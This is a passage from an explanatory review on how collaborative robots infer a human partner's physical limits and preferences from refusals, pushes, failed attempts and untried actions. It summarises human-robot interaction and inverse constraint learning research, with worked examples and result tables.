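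The pragmatic robot gets more out of a "no", but it makes a larger mistake if the person wasn't teaching. If she wanted salad and had only paused to look for a knife, it may purée her tomatoes. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove that this kind of mistake is the worse one in any game where both partners share the same reward:

teaching person, literal robot ≥ literal person, literal robot ≥ literal person, pragmatic robot

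The first inequality holds because a teaching person, by definition, does at least as well with a literal robot as one who isn't teaching. The second holds because the literal robot is the best partner for a literal person.

Milli and Dragan also used data from 60 people who moved through a grid where some tile colours were safe and others lost them points. Some participants knew that another person would learn from their route. The literal robot inferred the safe colours at least as accurately as the pragmatic one, even from people who were trying to teach. One reason may be that people vary, since the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70% of the teachers. But in simulations, this variation explained only part of the gap.

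Improving the model's predictions may not solve the problem. Milli and Dragan prove that a model can predict people's actions more accurately but infer their goals less accurately. This can happen when the model improves on actions whose cause was already obvious but gets worse at interpreting ambiguous ones. A robot could therefore become better at predicting refusals but worse at inferring the reasons for them.

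### Refusing in order to steer

Someone who is teaching wants the robot to know the truth, but a person may care more about what it does next. Katt and Kaski model this in *Theory of Mind in Human-in-the-Loop*, a short paper in *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026). The user has a picture of what the AI believes and gives whatever feedback would improve that belief for her purposes:

P(answer) ∝ exp(value to the user of what she thinks the AI will believe after the answer)

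Suppose a storeroom worker is happy to carry heavy boxes but wants only about half of them. She thinks the robot has counted nine acceptances and one refusal, so it estimates that she will accept 90% of the time. If she refuses eight boxes in a row, the estimate falls to 9/18, or one half. That estimate is useful because it matches the share she wants, even though she would have been happy to carry any of the eight boxes she refused. But if the robot had actually started with one acceptance and one refusal, the same eight refusals would lower its estimate to 1/10, and it might almost stop offering her boxes.

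Katt and Kaski found a similar pattern in simulations of an AI searching for the option a user likes best. Users who understood the AI could steer it to that option with much less error than if they had answered truthfully, but users who misunderstood it made the search worse. In a second simulation, users of a recommendation system slowed its learning considerably by labelling their favourites and items that fell just short. These tests used standard learning methods, so they show why an AI might need to take steering into account but not how well it could do so.

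Under this model, the robot learns less about the box from a "no" and more about what the worker thinks the robot believes. Her answers are also no longer independent, because the eighth refusal depends on the effect she thinks the first seven had. To interpret her answers, the robot needs to know both her objective and what she thinks it believes, and Katt and Kaski's method assumes it knows both.

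People sometimes behave like this. In *Human Strategic Steering Improves Performance of Interactive Optimization*, Colella, Daee and colleagues (2020) asked 21 people to help an algorithm find the highest point of a curve that only they could see. The algorithm chose a position, and the participant reported the curve's height there. Participants often gave false heights to steer the algorithm towards better positions, and the results were significantly better than when the same algorithm received truthful answers. However, participants could see the algorithm's current estimate of the curve, and in a small pilot without this display, people were much worse at steering.

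People also steer more familiar software. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) analysed how 657 people used a music player that chose songs at random. Participants who were told that the system relied mostly on likes and dislikes rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 among those told that it relied mostly on listening time. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they tried to influence the recommendation systems they normally used. To avoid getting too many similar recommendations, some ignored things they liked, which a system that assumes honest feedback would treat as a lack of interest.

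### Saying which jobs they want

Some recent robots let people state their preferences. In a 2026 experiment, *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning*, participants could tell a robot which parts of a shared construction task they wanted to do, with requests such as "Do the upper part of the tree". All but two preferred this to always splitting the work evenly, and they mentioned feeling more in control.

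Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation*, go further with MICoBot, a robot that negotiates household jobs aloud. It treats a request such as "I'll close the box" as a constraint on its plan, and drops the latest request only if no plan can satisfy all the requests. It uses a language model to estimate from the conversation how likely the person is to agree to each job. It then divides the expected penalty for the person doing the job by that probability, so a job they would accept half the time carries twice the penalty. In trials with 18 people, MICoBot completed more tasks than a robot controlled by a language model alone, and more than 75% of participants preferred it.

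However, MICoBot assumes that people are able to do every job, though they may be unwilling or unavailable. If someone refused a job because of a bad back and didn't explain why, it would interpret the refusal as reluctance.

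## Pushing back and failing to lift: signs of physical limits

People sometimes refuse without words. Someone carrying a table with a robot may pull her end down when the robot lifts it too high, and a worker with a bad back may try to lift a box and give up. MICoBot would probably miss the meaning of both actions, because it estimates people's willingness only from conversation. Robots that detect pushes and failed attempts are more likely to notice a physical limit, though they can also misread these signs.

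### A push on a shared load

In *Online Learning of Human Constraints from Feedback in Shared Autonomy*, Zhu, Le and colleagues (2024) propose a robot that learns a person's physical limits from the forces she applies while they carry something together. These limits depend on her height, strength and fatigue, so the robot has to learn them during the job.

The robot tries to learn a region of feasible joint actions. A joint action is a pair, consisting of what the robot does and what the person does at the same moment, and the region contains the pairs that both of them can manage:

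person's limits ≤ (robot's action, person's action) ≤ robot's limits

The upper edge of the region follows from the robot's own joint limits, but the robot has to learn the lower edge, which depends on the person.

The robot measures the "wrench" that the person applies, which consists of three forces and three torques. It then gives its current behaviour one of two labels, depending on whether the wrench is above a threshold δ. A classifier learns to predict the labels from the situation, the wrench and both partners' actions. In the simplest case, the classifier draws a flat boundary between feasible and infeasible actions.

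The difficulty is deciding which label a push should get. Zhu and colleagues assume that a person pushes when she reaches the limit of what she can physically do, so a push should mean that the robot's behaviour is outside the region. But their formula does the opposite:

- wrench above δ: positive (inside the region)
- wrench at or below δ: negative (outside the region)

Suppose the robot raises its end of a table to 0.9, 1.0, 1.3 and 1.4 metres. The person walks along comfortably at the two lower heights and pulls the table down at the two higher ones. If pulling means she has reached a limit, the classifier will put the boundary at about 1.15 metres and the robot will keep the table below it. If the robot follows the formula, it will use the same boundary but keep the table above it.

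Zhu and colleagues justify their formula by saying that a reading below the threshold means the robot detects no human action, possibly because the person is outside the range in which she can help. That would be right if the robot had lifted the table out of her hands. But she also has no reason to push if she is happy with the robot's movements, so the absence of force could mean either that everything is fine or that she has let go.

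A more consistent rule might label the action that provoked a push as infeasible and the action that resulted from the push as feasible, since Zhu and colleagues assume that people push to bring the joint action back into their comfort zone. The robot would still need a way to check that a person who isn't pushing is holding her end. The threshold would also have to allow for the force she uses just to support the load.

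Zhu and colleagues' trial does not show which labels are right. Two people each carried a heavy object with a robot five times, while the robot moved compliantly so that they could influence it. The forces and torques differed between the two people and from run to run. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference between the people to physical constraints such as strength and height, but it could also reflect habit or a different idea of the best route. They did not test whether the robot could infer anyone's limits from these measurements, or whether doing so would help the team.

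Another robot might take the same push as a sign that it has misjudged where the person wants to go. *Constraint-Aware Intent Estimation for Dynamic Human-Robot Object Co-Manipulation* (2024) takes roughly this approach, with a robot that estimates its partner's intended motion and helps only when its confidence is high. This confidence depends on how closely the actual speed matches the expected speed, so a push lowers it immediately. If the person pulled on the table, this robot's confidence in the destination would fall, whereas Zhu and colleagues' robot would adjust its estimate of how high the person can reach.

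### Watching a partner fail

Du, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Human-AI Cooperation*, study partners who try things they may be unable to do. Their benchmark, CHAIC, takes place in a simulated 3D world. A helper has to work out what its partner wants and what the partner can't do, and then help move objects to a goal before time runs out. The partners are also simulated:

- a child who can't reach above 1.5 metres
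- a wheelchair user who can reach objects between 0.25 and 1.5 metres from the ground, and whom furniture can block
- a person walking slowly with a bicycle and a child
- a frail person with a sixth of the normal strength

An action within the partner's limits succeeds. Beyond them, the probability of success is

P(success) = exp(−excess / a) / b

where the excess is the amount by which the action goes over the limit, and a and b are constants. If an action exceeds two limits, such as weight and height, the simulator multiplies the two probabilities.

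The frail partner's strength is 100 and the helper's is 600, while the furniture weighs between 50 and 900. With illustrative constants of a = 100 and b = 2, the frail partner would have a 30% chance of lifting a piece that weighs 150, an 18% chance at 200 and a 2% chance at 400. The helper could lift all three. The partner's limit is therefore not quite a hard constraint, because she will occasionally lift something too heavy for her.

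Du and colleagues' own helper has five modules:

1. The perception module finds objects in the camera image.
2. The memory module keeps a map of the surroundings and a record of what has happened.
3. The behaviour module watches short video clips of the partner and recognises six kinds of event, including successful and failed attempts to pick something up or put it down.
4. The decision module gives this information to a language model, GPT-4, which chooses the next step from a list.
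5. The execution module turns that step into movements.

GPT-4 receives a list of the actions the helper has seen, each marked as a success or failure, and has to infer the partner's limits from it. The helper has no explicit estimate of the partner's strength or reach. The behaviour module identified 86% of clips correctly in validation, but during the tasks, distance and obstacles often made the partner hard to see.

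Du and colleagues tested each helper on 12 new episodes of each task. The table gives the percentage of target objects that the team delivered. The helper with fixed rules chose objects without trying to infer which ones the partner wanted. The informed helper followed similar rules but knew the partner's goal, the identity of every object and the team's progress.

| Task | Partner | No helper | Random helper | Fixed rules | GPT-4 with behaviour module | Informed helper |
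|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | Normal | 53 | 52 | 64 | 65 | 77 |
| High targets | Child | 30 | 27 | 35 | 38 | 49 |
| High containers | Child | 37 | 36 | 45 | 49 | 69 |
| High goal location | Child | 28 | 33 | 35 | 36 | 61 |
| Low targets | Wheelchair user | 51 | 50 | 66 | 70 | 82 |
| Obstacles | Wheelchair user | 7 | 21 | 44 | 42 | 60 |
| Shopping | Person with bicycle | 37 | 39 | 49 | 58 | 61 |
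| Moving house | Frail person | 17 | 48 | 65 | 69 | 76 |

The GPT-4 helper did better than fixed rules in seven of the eight tasks, but most of the differences are small. With standard errors of 2 to 5 percentage points, only the 9-point lead in the shopping task is clearly larger than chance would explain. A helper that fed camera images directly to GPT-4o, a related model, did slightly better than the GPT-4 helper at moving house but worse in the other seven tasks. When the goal location was high, the team delivered less with the GPT-4o helper than with no helper, partly because the helper kept following its partner and sometimes got in the way. Du and colleagues ran the main tests in May and June 2024, so newer models might do much better.

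Few if any tasks offer clear evidence that the GPT-4 helper benefited from inferring a physical limit. In the shopping task, 74% of the objects it delivered were ones the partner wanted, compared with 44% for the helper with fixed rules, probably because it worked out what the partner was buying. The prompt had already told GPT-4 that the partner moved slowly and had to stop to load the bicycle. When moving house, even the random helper raised the score from 17% to 48%, because it was six times as strong as its partner. When there were obstacles in the way, the helpers based on language models often went off to collect objects by themselves, though it would have been more sensible to clear a path for the wheelchair user first.

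The informed helper did better than the others in every task, but its extra information was about goals and objects, not the partner's limits, so its results don't settle the matter either.

### An explicit estimate of ability

*Smart Help* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is a related benchmark that tests what an estimate of ability contributes. It simulates a partner in a kitchen with six capabilities: how high it can reach, how much it can lift, and how well it can open, close, switch on and switch off appliances. A neural network estimates the partner's capabilities and current goal from a short sequence of its actions, including whether each one succeeded.

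Smart Help also discourages the helper from taking over. Cao and colleagues argue that unnecessary help can damage a person's self-esteem and deprive her of practice. The helper earns 20 points for completing one of the partner's goals but loses 30 if the partner could have done it alone, a net loss of 10. In one example, the partner wants to put a potato in the microwave but fails to open the door. The helper opens the door and leaves the partner to do the rest.

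Without this penalty, teams completed 41.9% of tasks when the helper estimated its partner's capabilities and 37.4% when it did not. That is a difference of 19 tasks in 420 runs, which could easily be chance. The estimate also made teams slightly slower on average. Adding the penalty late in training made the help better targeted without changing the success rate much. Cao and colleagues calculated which help was necessary from the simulated partner's capabilities, and did not ask people whether they felt better about the help.

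When Du and colleagues trained the Smart Help method on CHAIC, teams delivered less than the partner did alone in five of the eight tasks. The method predicted the partner's goals with 93% accuracy and its constraints with little error, and it received correct information about what the partner was doing. Du and colleagues blame the poor results on the difficulty of learning from images and on the slow simulator, which limited training time. A helper can therefore estimate its partner's constraints well and still be bad at helping.

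### A failed lift compared with a refusal

In CHAIC, one failed attempt proves that the action was beyond the partner's limits. People sometimes fail at things they can normally do, but a failed attempt is usually better evidence of inability than a refusal. Someone who really tries has shown she is willing.

In the storeroom example, a refusal multiplied the odds of inability against distrust by only about 1.19. Now suppose the worker agrees, tries to lift the heavy box and fails. If a worker who can't lift such boxes fails 90% of the time and any other worker fails 5% of the time, the failure multiplies the odds of inability by 18.

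The robot should also consider why she agreed to try. A worker who knows she can't lift the box will seldom try, so the attempt is evidence that she can. The table combines the two probabilities.

| Cause | Probability that she tries | Probability that she then fails | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No obstacle | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| Cannot lift | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.045 |
| Prefers other work | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
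| Distrusts the robot | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.010 |

Together, the attempt and the failure multiply the odds of inability against distrust by 4.5, about as much as nine refusals in a row. But they don't change the odds of inability against no obstacle. A worker who can lift the box but slipped is still seven times as likely as one who can't lift it, because the robot began by assuming that most workers have no obstacle. If the worker tries and fails again, the odds become about 2.6 to 1 in favour of inability. A failed attempt is therefore good evidence against unwillingness, but the robot may need to see another to rule out bad luck.

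CHAIC's partners make the inference easier because they follow simple rules that send them to the nearest target, whether or not they can handle it. People usually know something about their own limits, so a worker with a bad back may never attempt the lift that would reveal it. A robot shouldn't encourage her to try just to learn her limits.

### Causes the robot has not considered

Both kinds of evidence can mislead a robot if its list of explanations leaves out the true one, a problem called misspecification. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) presents a way for the robot to detect that none of its explanations fits.

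Their method uses the number β from noisily rational choice, which sets how reliably a person picks the better option. Robots usually treat β as fixed. Bobu and colleagues' robot estimates it together with the person's objective, θ:

new belief in (θ, β) ∝ P(person's action | θ, β) × old belief in (θ, β)

The robot will infer a high β for an objective that explains her actions well. If her actions look random under every objective it knows, it will infer a low β for all of them. At β = 0, every action is equally likely whatever she wants, so the robot learns nothing about her objective from her actions.

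Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup past a laptop, and a person with a stiff shoulder pushes the arm towards herself because she can't reach the cup. The robot assumes she wants the cup either closer to the table or further from the laptop. She could push the arm down, up, away from the laptop or towards herself. The best push for each objective is worth 1 and the others 0, except that a push towards her also lowers the cup slightly, which is worth 0.3 if she wants it closer to the table.

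With β fixed at 3 and even odds at the start, three such pushes make the robot 93% sure that she wants the cup near the table. If the robot instead starts out treating β = 3 and β = 0 as equally likely, the same pushes make it 97% sure that β is 0. It is then only 51% sure that she wants the cup near the table, compared with 50% before she pushed.

This full calculation is too slow for a robot that has to respond to pushes as they happen. Bobu and colleagues therefore have it compare the person's push with the smallest push that would have had the same effect on the features it knows about. The estimate is

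β = k / [2λ × (size of actual push² − size of smallest push²)]

where k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is the weight the model gives to effort. If she pushes with a force of 5 units where 4 would have been enough, the difference between the squares is 9. If 1 would have been enough, the difference is 24, so the estimated β is less than half as large. Most of her effort apparently went into something the robot doesn't know about.

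The robot converts this estimate into a weight p between 0 and 1, using data from earlier pushes whose purpose the researchers knew. The weight reflects how likely it is that one of its known features explains the push. The robot then changes its estimate of what she cares about:

new estimate = old estimate − α × p × (features after the push − features before it)

Here α sets how fast the robot learns. At p = 1, it learns as much as an ordinary robot would, and at p = 0, it doesn't change its estimate.

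Bobu and colleagues tested this with 12 people and a real robot arm that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. They told participants what to correct. In half of the tasks, the robot knew about the relevant feature, and estimating β made no significant difference to its performance compared with keeping β fixed. In the other half, the feature was missing, and the robot that estimated β ended up significantly closer to the desired behaviour (p = 0.001). Participants also reported less unintended learning with it (p = 0.0046), but didn't find it significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This is reasonable, since the method keeps the robot from learning something wrong from a correction but can't teach it what the person meant.

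Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot sharing a task with a person should stop and ask for clarification when β is low for every explanation. They suggest that in other settings it could ignore the correction and carry on. Ignoring the correction would be a poor response to the person with the stiff shoulder, who would have to keep pushing.

The method can also fail to detect that the true cause is missing from the robot's list of explanations. In another test, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide the arm so that the cup stayed away from their bodies, a goal that wasn't on the list. From one starting position, some of the routes also happened to avoid the laptop, and the robot confidently concluded that people were trying to avoid it. More varied examples would help, but the problem gets worse as the list grows, because one of the explanations is more likely to fit by accident.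 A low β also doesn't show whether the robot's list is incomplete or its model of how people choose is wrong.

This method would help the storeroom robot less. A push has a size and a direction, so it can clearly fail to match any of the robot's explanations. But a plain "no" is what the robot would expect from a worker who can't lift the box, prefers other work or distrusts the robot. If she refused because she thought the robot meant a different box, her answer would still fit those explanations. The robot would need to see a pattern that none of them predicts, such as the worker refusing a light box and then accepting a heavier one.

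### Limits that change

Even a correct estimate can go out of date. A worker who lifts 20-kilogram boxes easily at nine in the morning may struggle by four in the afternoon, and someone with a strained wrist may be fine in a month.

A robot that overestimates how much its partner can lift will usually discover the error, because it keeps offering her heavy boxes and she keeps refusing or failing to lift them. If it underestimates her, it may stop offering heavy boxes, so she has no chance to show that she can lift them.

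This can happen even if her ability never changes. Suppose the robot estimates her capability by counting successes and failures, as Lee and colleagues' robot does, and starts with one imaginary attempt of each kind. It offers her heavy boxes until its estimate falls below one half, which happens as soon as her failures outnumber her successes. If she can lift 80% of them, there is a 20% chance that she fails on the first box and is never offered another. The chance that the robot eventually stops offering her heavy boxes is 0.20/0.80, or 25%, so she could permanently lose a job she does well, with nothing in the robot's records to suggest a mistake.

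Compliance estimates have the same problem. In one of Yu and colleagues' simulations with MICoBot, the simulated person always refused the first request for help but would agree to the second. After the first refusal, the robot lowered its estimate of her willingness to 25% and assigned itself three of the five steps, all of which it had planned to give her. It had to ask again only because it couldn't open the package by itself.

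With one of the real participants, MICoBot similarly put the chance of getting help at 5% after two refusals. It then explained that it couldn't use scissors, the participant agreed to the next two requests, and the estimate rose to 80%. Across the trials with people, negotiation raised the acceptance of MICoBot's requests from 55% to 86%. MICoBot also updates its estimate from ordinary remarks, so a friendly "thank you" can raise it between requests. But asking again is a good remedy only if the person is reluctant or has misunderstood, because someone with a bad back might risk injury by giving in to a robot that explains how much it needs her help.

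A robot can also monitor a person's condition directly. *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), a review, describes an assembly system that tracks people's movements to estimate how much energy they have used. When someone's fatigue passes a safe limit, the system gives some of her tasks to the robot until she recovers. Another robot measures the electrical activity of the shoulder muscles. It follows the person's lead at first and gradually takes on more of the effort as she tires. These systems can detect recovery without anyone attempting a lift, but they measure only fatigue, so a shoulder sensor won't detect a strained wrist.

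Another remedy is to give old evidence less weight. *Incremental Learning of Probabilistic Movement Primitives (ProMPs) for Human-Robot Cooperation* (2021) uses a forgetting factor to favor recent demonstrations. When the task changed partway through a series of demonstrations, the robot's learned movement changed to match. But this robot forgets old demonstrations only as new ones arrive. A robot that has stopped offering heavy boxes gets no new evidence about them, so it has to discount old evidence as time passes.

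Suppose a worker with a strained wrist fails to lift three boxes, which lowers the robot's estimate of her capability from 0.50 to 0.20. If the robot halves the weight of these failures every week, the estimate rises to 0.29 after one week, 0.36 after two and 0.46 after four. Eventually it becomes worth offering her a box again, and her response will show whether she has recovered.

The robot may also be able to use evidence from other jobs. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) presents a method that keeps a belief about a partner's whole set of capabilities instead of estimating each one separately. In one test, the partner changed to a different type after five tasks. The method replaced its old belief, and the distance between the estimated and true capabilities fell to about 0.1, where 0 is a perfect match. If a strained wrist makes it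 hard both to lift boxes and to open jars, a worker who starts opening jars again has probably recovered enough to be offered a box.

How long the robot should assume a physical limit still applies depends on the limit. A strained wrist may heal in weeks, but a wheelchair user will not want a robot to ask her every month whether she can reach the top shelf.

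## Actions a partner never tries

A robot can observe a failed lift, but often its partner never attempts one. A storeroom worker may go a month without picking up a heavy box, either because she can't or because a colleague always gets there first. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* gives a similar example, in which a person leaves a bulky object for a household robot to carry. She may be unable to carry it, or she may prefer to divide the work that way.

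This is usually weaker evidence than a refusal, because nobody has put the question to her. How much the robot can learn depends on how likely she would have been to lift the box if she could. Call that probability q, and assume that a worker who can't lift the box never tries. Each time she leaves it alone, the odds that she is unable rise by a factor of

1 / (1 − q)

If one of the partner's colleagues usually moves the heavy boxes and q is 0.05, the factor is about 1.05. Starting from even odds, the robot would need to see the partner leave 45 boxes alone to reach odds of ten to one. If the box is blocking her way and q is 0.9, one occasion is enough. The robot therefore needs an estimate of how attractive the untried action was to her.

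### The shorter aisle

Inverse constraint learning means inferring an agent's constraints from its behavior. Most methods assume that the observer knows the agent's rewards and can work out what it would have done without constraints. If the agent passes up a higher-reward option, a constraint may have ruled that option out. Scobee and Sastry turn this inference into a calculation, representing a hard constraint by removing actions.

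Suppose a storeroom floor is a grid five squares wide and three deep. Shelves separate the three rows except at the two ends, so anyone crossing the room has to use one of three aisles. The robot's partner goes from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right, which takes 4 moves by the bottom aisle, 6 by the middle one and 8 by the top one. If each move costs 1 point and β is 1, a noisily rational partner chooses each route with probability

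P(route) = exp(−moves) / Σ exp(−moves)

where the sum runs over the routes that are allowed. Forbidding an aisle removes its term from the sum, which makes the remaining routes more probable. Suppose the partner takes the middle aisle five times in a row.

| Aisle | Moves | Probability with no constraint | How much more likely the five trips become if this aisle is forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 4 | 87% | 24,000 times |
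| Middle | 6 | 12% | Ruled out, because the partner used it |
| Top | 8 | 2% | 1.08 times |

Scobee and Sastry choose the constraint that removes the most probability without ruling out anything the agent did. In this example, that constraint is a ban on the bottom aisle. The top aisle might be closed too, but the partner would hardly ever use it even if it were open, so the five trips are almost no evidence either way.

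Forbidding both aisles would fit the trips even better, since the partner would then have no alternative to the middle one. The best fit always comes from forbidding everything the agent hasn't done. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding one constraint at a time and stopping when the next one barely improves the fit.

The researchers tested the method on 100 simulated trips across a 9-by-9 grid. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because agents heading for the bottom-right corner would almost never make that move anyway. With fewer trips, more of the constraints it inferred were false. The researchers also used walks across an empty space to learn how people normally cross it, then recorded 16 people walking around an obstacle on the floor there. The method detected the obstacle but also marked three squares that were not part of it.

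The method can learn a constraint only if every example satisfies it. If a worker once lifted a heavy box in an emergency, the robot could not learn that she normally can't lift one.

An observer also can't tell from an untaken route whether the agent was unable to use it or disliked it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which this difference matters once the rewards change. The shortest path earns 10 points and the next shortest earns 9, but the agent always takes the longer one. Either a ban on a location along the shortest path or a penalty of 1.5 for passing it would explain this choice. If the longer path earned only 8, an agent under the ban would still have to take it, while an agent facing the penalty would switch to the shortest path, which would be worth 8.5 after the penalty.

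Some recent methods construct the options an expert didn't take. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) presents a method that learns how the system moves from an expert's examples, then simulates similar behaviour that would have earned a higher reward. It treats this behaviour as examples of what the constraint forbids. This avoids the trial and error of many earlier methods, which could itself break the constraint. Zhang and colleagues tested their method only in simulation, and it depends on an accurate model of movement. If the model includes a shortcut that doesn't exist, the method may wrongly infer that a constraint kept the expert from taking it.

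### Limits that depend on how the partner moves

*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that inverse constraint learning tends to recover something broader than the rule the agent is following. If a driver must not hit a tree, the rule forbids only the positions in which the car has hit it. But a successful driver also stays out of every situation in which a crash has become unavoidable, such as heading for the tree too fast to stop or turn. The backward reachable tube is the set of all these situations, including the crash itself.

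An observer who sees only successful drives can't tell whether the driver is avoiding the tree or the whole tube, because the best way to drive is the same in both cases. A car that enters the tube will eventually hit the tree, so a driver who never hits the tree never enters the tube. A driver who avoids the tube also avoids the tree, because the tree is inside it.

The size of the tube depends on the vehicle. A trolley moving at 2 metres per second needs 2 metres to stop if its brakes slow it by 1 metre per second squared. A second trolley with brakes four times as strong needs only half a metre. Someone who watched the first trolley would conclude that no vehicle may approach a wall at that speed from less than 2 metres away, even though the second can do so safely until it is half a metre away.

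Qadri and colleagues checked this with two simulated cars driving around a circular obstacle. One could turn and change speed about twice as sharply as the other. The team learned a constraint for each car from about 200 tasks and compared it with the car's numerically calculated tube. The agile car's tube was almost the same as the obstacle, while the other car's was larger. Both learned constraints resembled their tubes but did not match them exactly, partly because the examples did not cover every situation.

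How well a learned constraint works for another car depends on how agile each car is. A constraint learned from a very agile car works for a sluggish one, since it marks little more than the obstacle and the sluggish car can plan its own safety margin, but a constraint learned from a sluggish car makes an agile one too cautious. A moderately agile car's constraint also makes a sluggish car too cautious, because the constraint already includes a margin and the sluggish car adds its own. Qadri and colleagues suggest learning from several vehicles and keeping only what all the constraints forbid, but they have not tested this.

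A robot that watches people could make the same mistake. If a worker with a heavily loaded trolley always avoids a ramp, the robot shouldn't conclude that the ramp is closed to her colleagues, or even to her when the trolley is empty. To predict what she will do in a new task, the robot needs to learn what she can do rather than where she goes.

Robots could also learn one another's limits by observation. In *Inverse Safety Filtering*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) have robots infer constraints from the actions of other robots whose software keeps them safe. This could help a team coordinate without resource-intensive communication.

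### How a helpful teammate hides a limit

*Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for inferring a partner's physical limits by watching it carry an object with a teammate. All the participants are simulated robots, so the results don't show how well the method would work with people.

A helper watches a demonstrator robot move an object with a partner robot that has an unknown limit, such as a joint that turns slowly. The helper sees every action and knows where the two robots are taking the object. It then replaces the demonstrator in a new task where obstacles block the direct path, without having seen how the partner behaves there. The partner never refuses anything, so the helper has to infer the limit from how the two robots worked together.

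The demonstrator makes this harder by compensating for the partner. Suppose the two robots carry a rod north-east, holding it at right angles to the direction of travel. If neither had a limit, both would push north-east, at 45° from due east. But the partner can push only within 15° of due east. If it pushes at 15° and the demonstrator pushes at 75°, their combined push is about 13% weaker but still at 45°. The rod moves north-east without turning, so its path gives no sign of the limit.

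The partner's own push is some evidence of a limit, but the partner might have chosen that direction without having one. The demonstrator's push is more revealing, because the demonstrator would have little reason to push at 75° unless it expected the partner to push too far east. As an invented example, suppose the partner would push at 15° with probability 0.5 if it had the limit and 0.1 if it didn't, and the demonstrator would push at 75° with probability 0.4 if the partner had the limit and 0.1 if it didn't. The partner's push alone multiplies the odds of a limit by 5, and the two pushes together multiply them by 20.

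This method works only if the demonstrator takes the limit into account, as it does in Ye and colleagues' model. The helper is partly learning what the demonstrator already knows. A new colleague who didn't know about a worker's bad back would not compensate for it, and a robot using this method could wrongly infer that her back was fine.

### Scoring both robots' actions

Ye and colleagues assume that both robots are noisily rational and share the same goal. If the partner's limit is c, each robot chooses an action with probability

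P(action | c) ∝ exp(expected value of the action / τ)

The expected value depends on what the other robot is likely to do. A higher temperature τ makes choices more random, which is the opposite of the effect of a higher β. Actions the partner cannot take get probability zero. Since each robot's choice depends on the other's, the program starts with both choosing at random and adjusts them in turn over several rounds.

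The score S(c) is the logarithm of the probability that the two robots would take all the actions the helper saw, if c were the true limit. The helper combines this with a prior probability p(c) for each candidate:

belief in c = p(c) × exp(S(c)) / Σ p(c′) × exp(S(c′))

This is Bayes' rule again, applied to pairs of actions. Ye and colleagues used it in three tasks of increasing difficulty:

| Task | What might limit the partner | Candidate limits |
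|---|---|---|
| Carrying a rod in two dimensions | The range of directions in which it can push | 2,665 |
| Carrying a beam with two fixed robot arms | Up to two restrictions on the speed or position of its joints | 172 |
| Carrying a beam with two arms on mobile bases | One of 25 limits on the base's movement, combined with one of 19 on the arm's | 475 |

In the second task, for example, each of the six joints can have a lower speed limit, a tighter lower position limit or a tighter upper one, which makes 18 possible restrictions. The 172 candidates are the case with no restriction, the 18 single restrictions and the 153 possible pairs.

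In the rod task, the program calculates the probabilities of the observed actions from learned estimates of their value. The robots' temperatures are unknown, so the program averages over 49 combinations. For the arms, this calculation would take too long, so Ye and colleagues trained neural networks to estimate the score from simulated examples with known limits. A separate check removes candidates inconsistent with the observed movement.

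The helper then plans its own movements instead of copying the demonstrator. It simulates many sequences of actions and predicts the partner's response to each, considering only responses it thinks the partner can perform. It keeps the best sequences and, in most tasks, generates more like them. It then carries out the first action of the best sequence and plans again. In the rod and fixed-arm tasks, the helper accounts for several possible limits on the partner's actions. In the mobile task, it relies on the most likely one.

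### How accurate the helper was

Ye and colleagues compared their method with CE-CM-Div, from *Partner Capability Estimation*'s work on unfamiliar teammates. CE-CM-Div simulates several ways a team might behave under each candidate limit and keeps the limits that produce paths close to those the team took. It doesn't compare individual actions. Ye and colleagues also tested a version of their own method that ignored the demonstrator's actions.

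The table shows the average share of yes-or-no facts about the partner's limit (such as whether a particular joint had a particular restriction) that each method got wrong.

| Task | Demonstrations | CE-CM-Div | Partner's actions only | Both robots' actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rod | 1 | 0.304 | 0.104 | 0.058 |
| Rod | 8 | 0.302 | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| Fixed arms | 1 | 0.074 | 0.068 | 0.031 |
| Fixed arms | 8 | 0.074 | 0.043 | 0.019 |
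| Mobile arms | 1 | 0.306 | 0.201 | 0.190 |
| Mobile arms | 8 | 0.250 | 0.042 | 0.009 |

Watching the demonstrator roughly halved the errors in the fixed-arm task. In the rod task, it helped mainly with only one or two demonstrations, because after eight the partner had shown enough by itself.

Low errors were easy to achieve for the fixed arms because most of the possible restrictions were absent. Ye and colleagues tested three limits in each task. For the fixed arms, these covered 54 yes-or-no facts, of which 4 were restrictions, so a helper that always guessed "no restrictions" would have an error of 0.074. CE-CM-Div did no better. The error of 0.019 for Ye and colleagues' method is about one wrong fact in 54.

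They then tested whether the estimates helped with the new tasks. They compared their helper with CE-CM-Div and three others: one that learned nothing about the partner's limit, one that imitated the demonstrator, and one that was given the true limit. Each helper had 27 attempts per task, and those that learned from demonstrations were given eight.

| Helper | Rod | Fixed arms | Mobile arms |
|---|---|---|---|
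| Knows the true limit | 96% | 89% | 70% |
| Infers it from both robots' actions | 93% | 85% | 63% |
| Uses CE-CM-Div | 56% | 44% | 37% |
| Learns nothing about the limit | 52% | 0% | 26% |
| Imitates the demonstrator | 0% | 0% | 0% |

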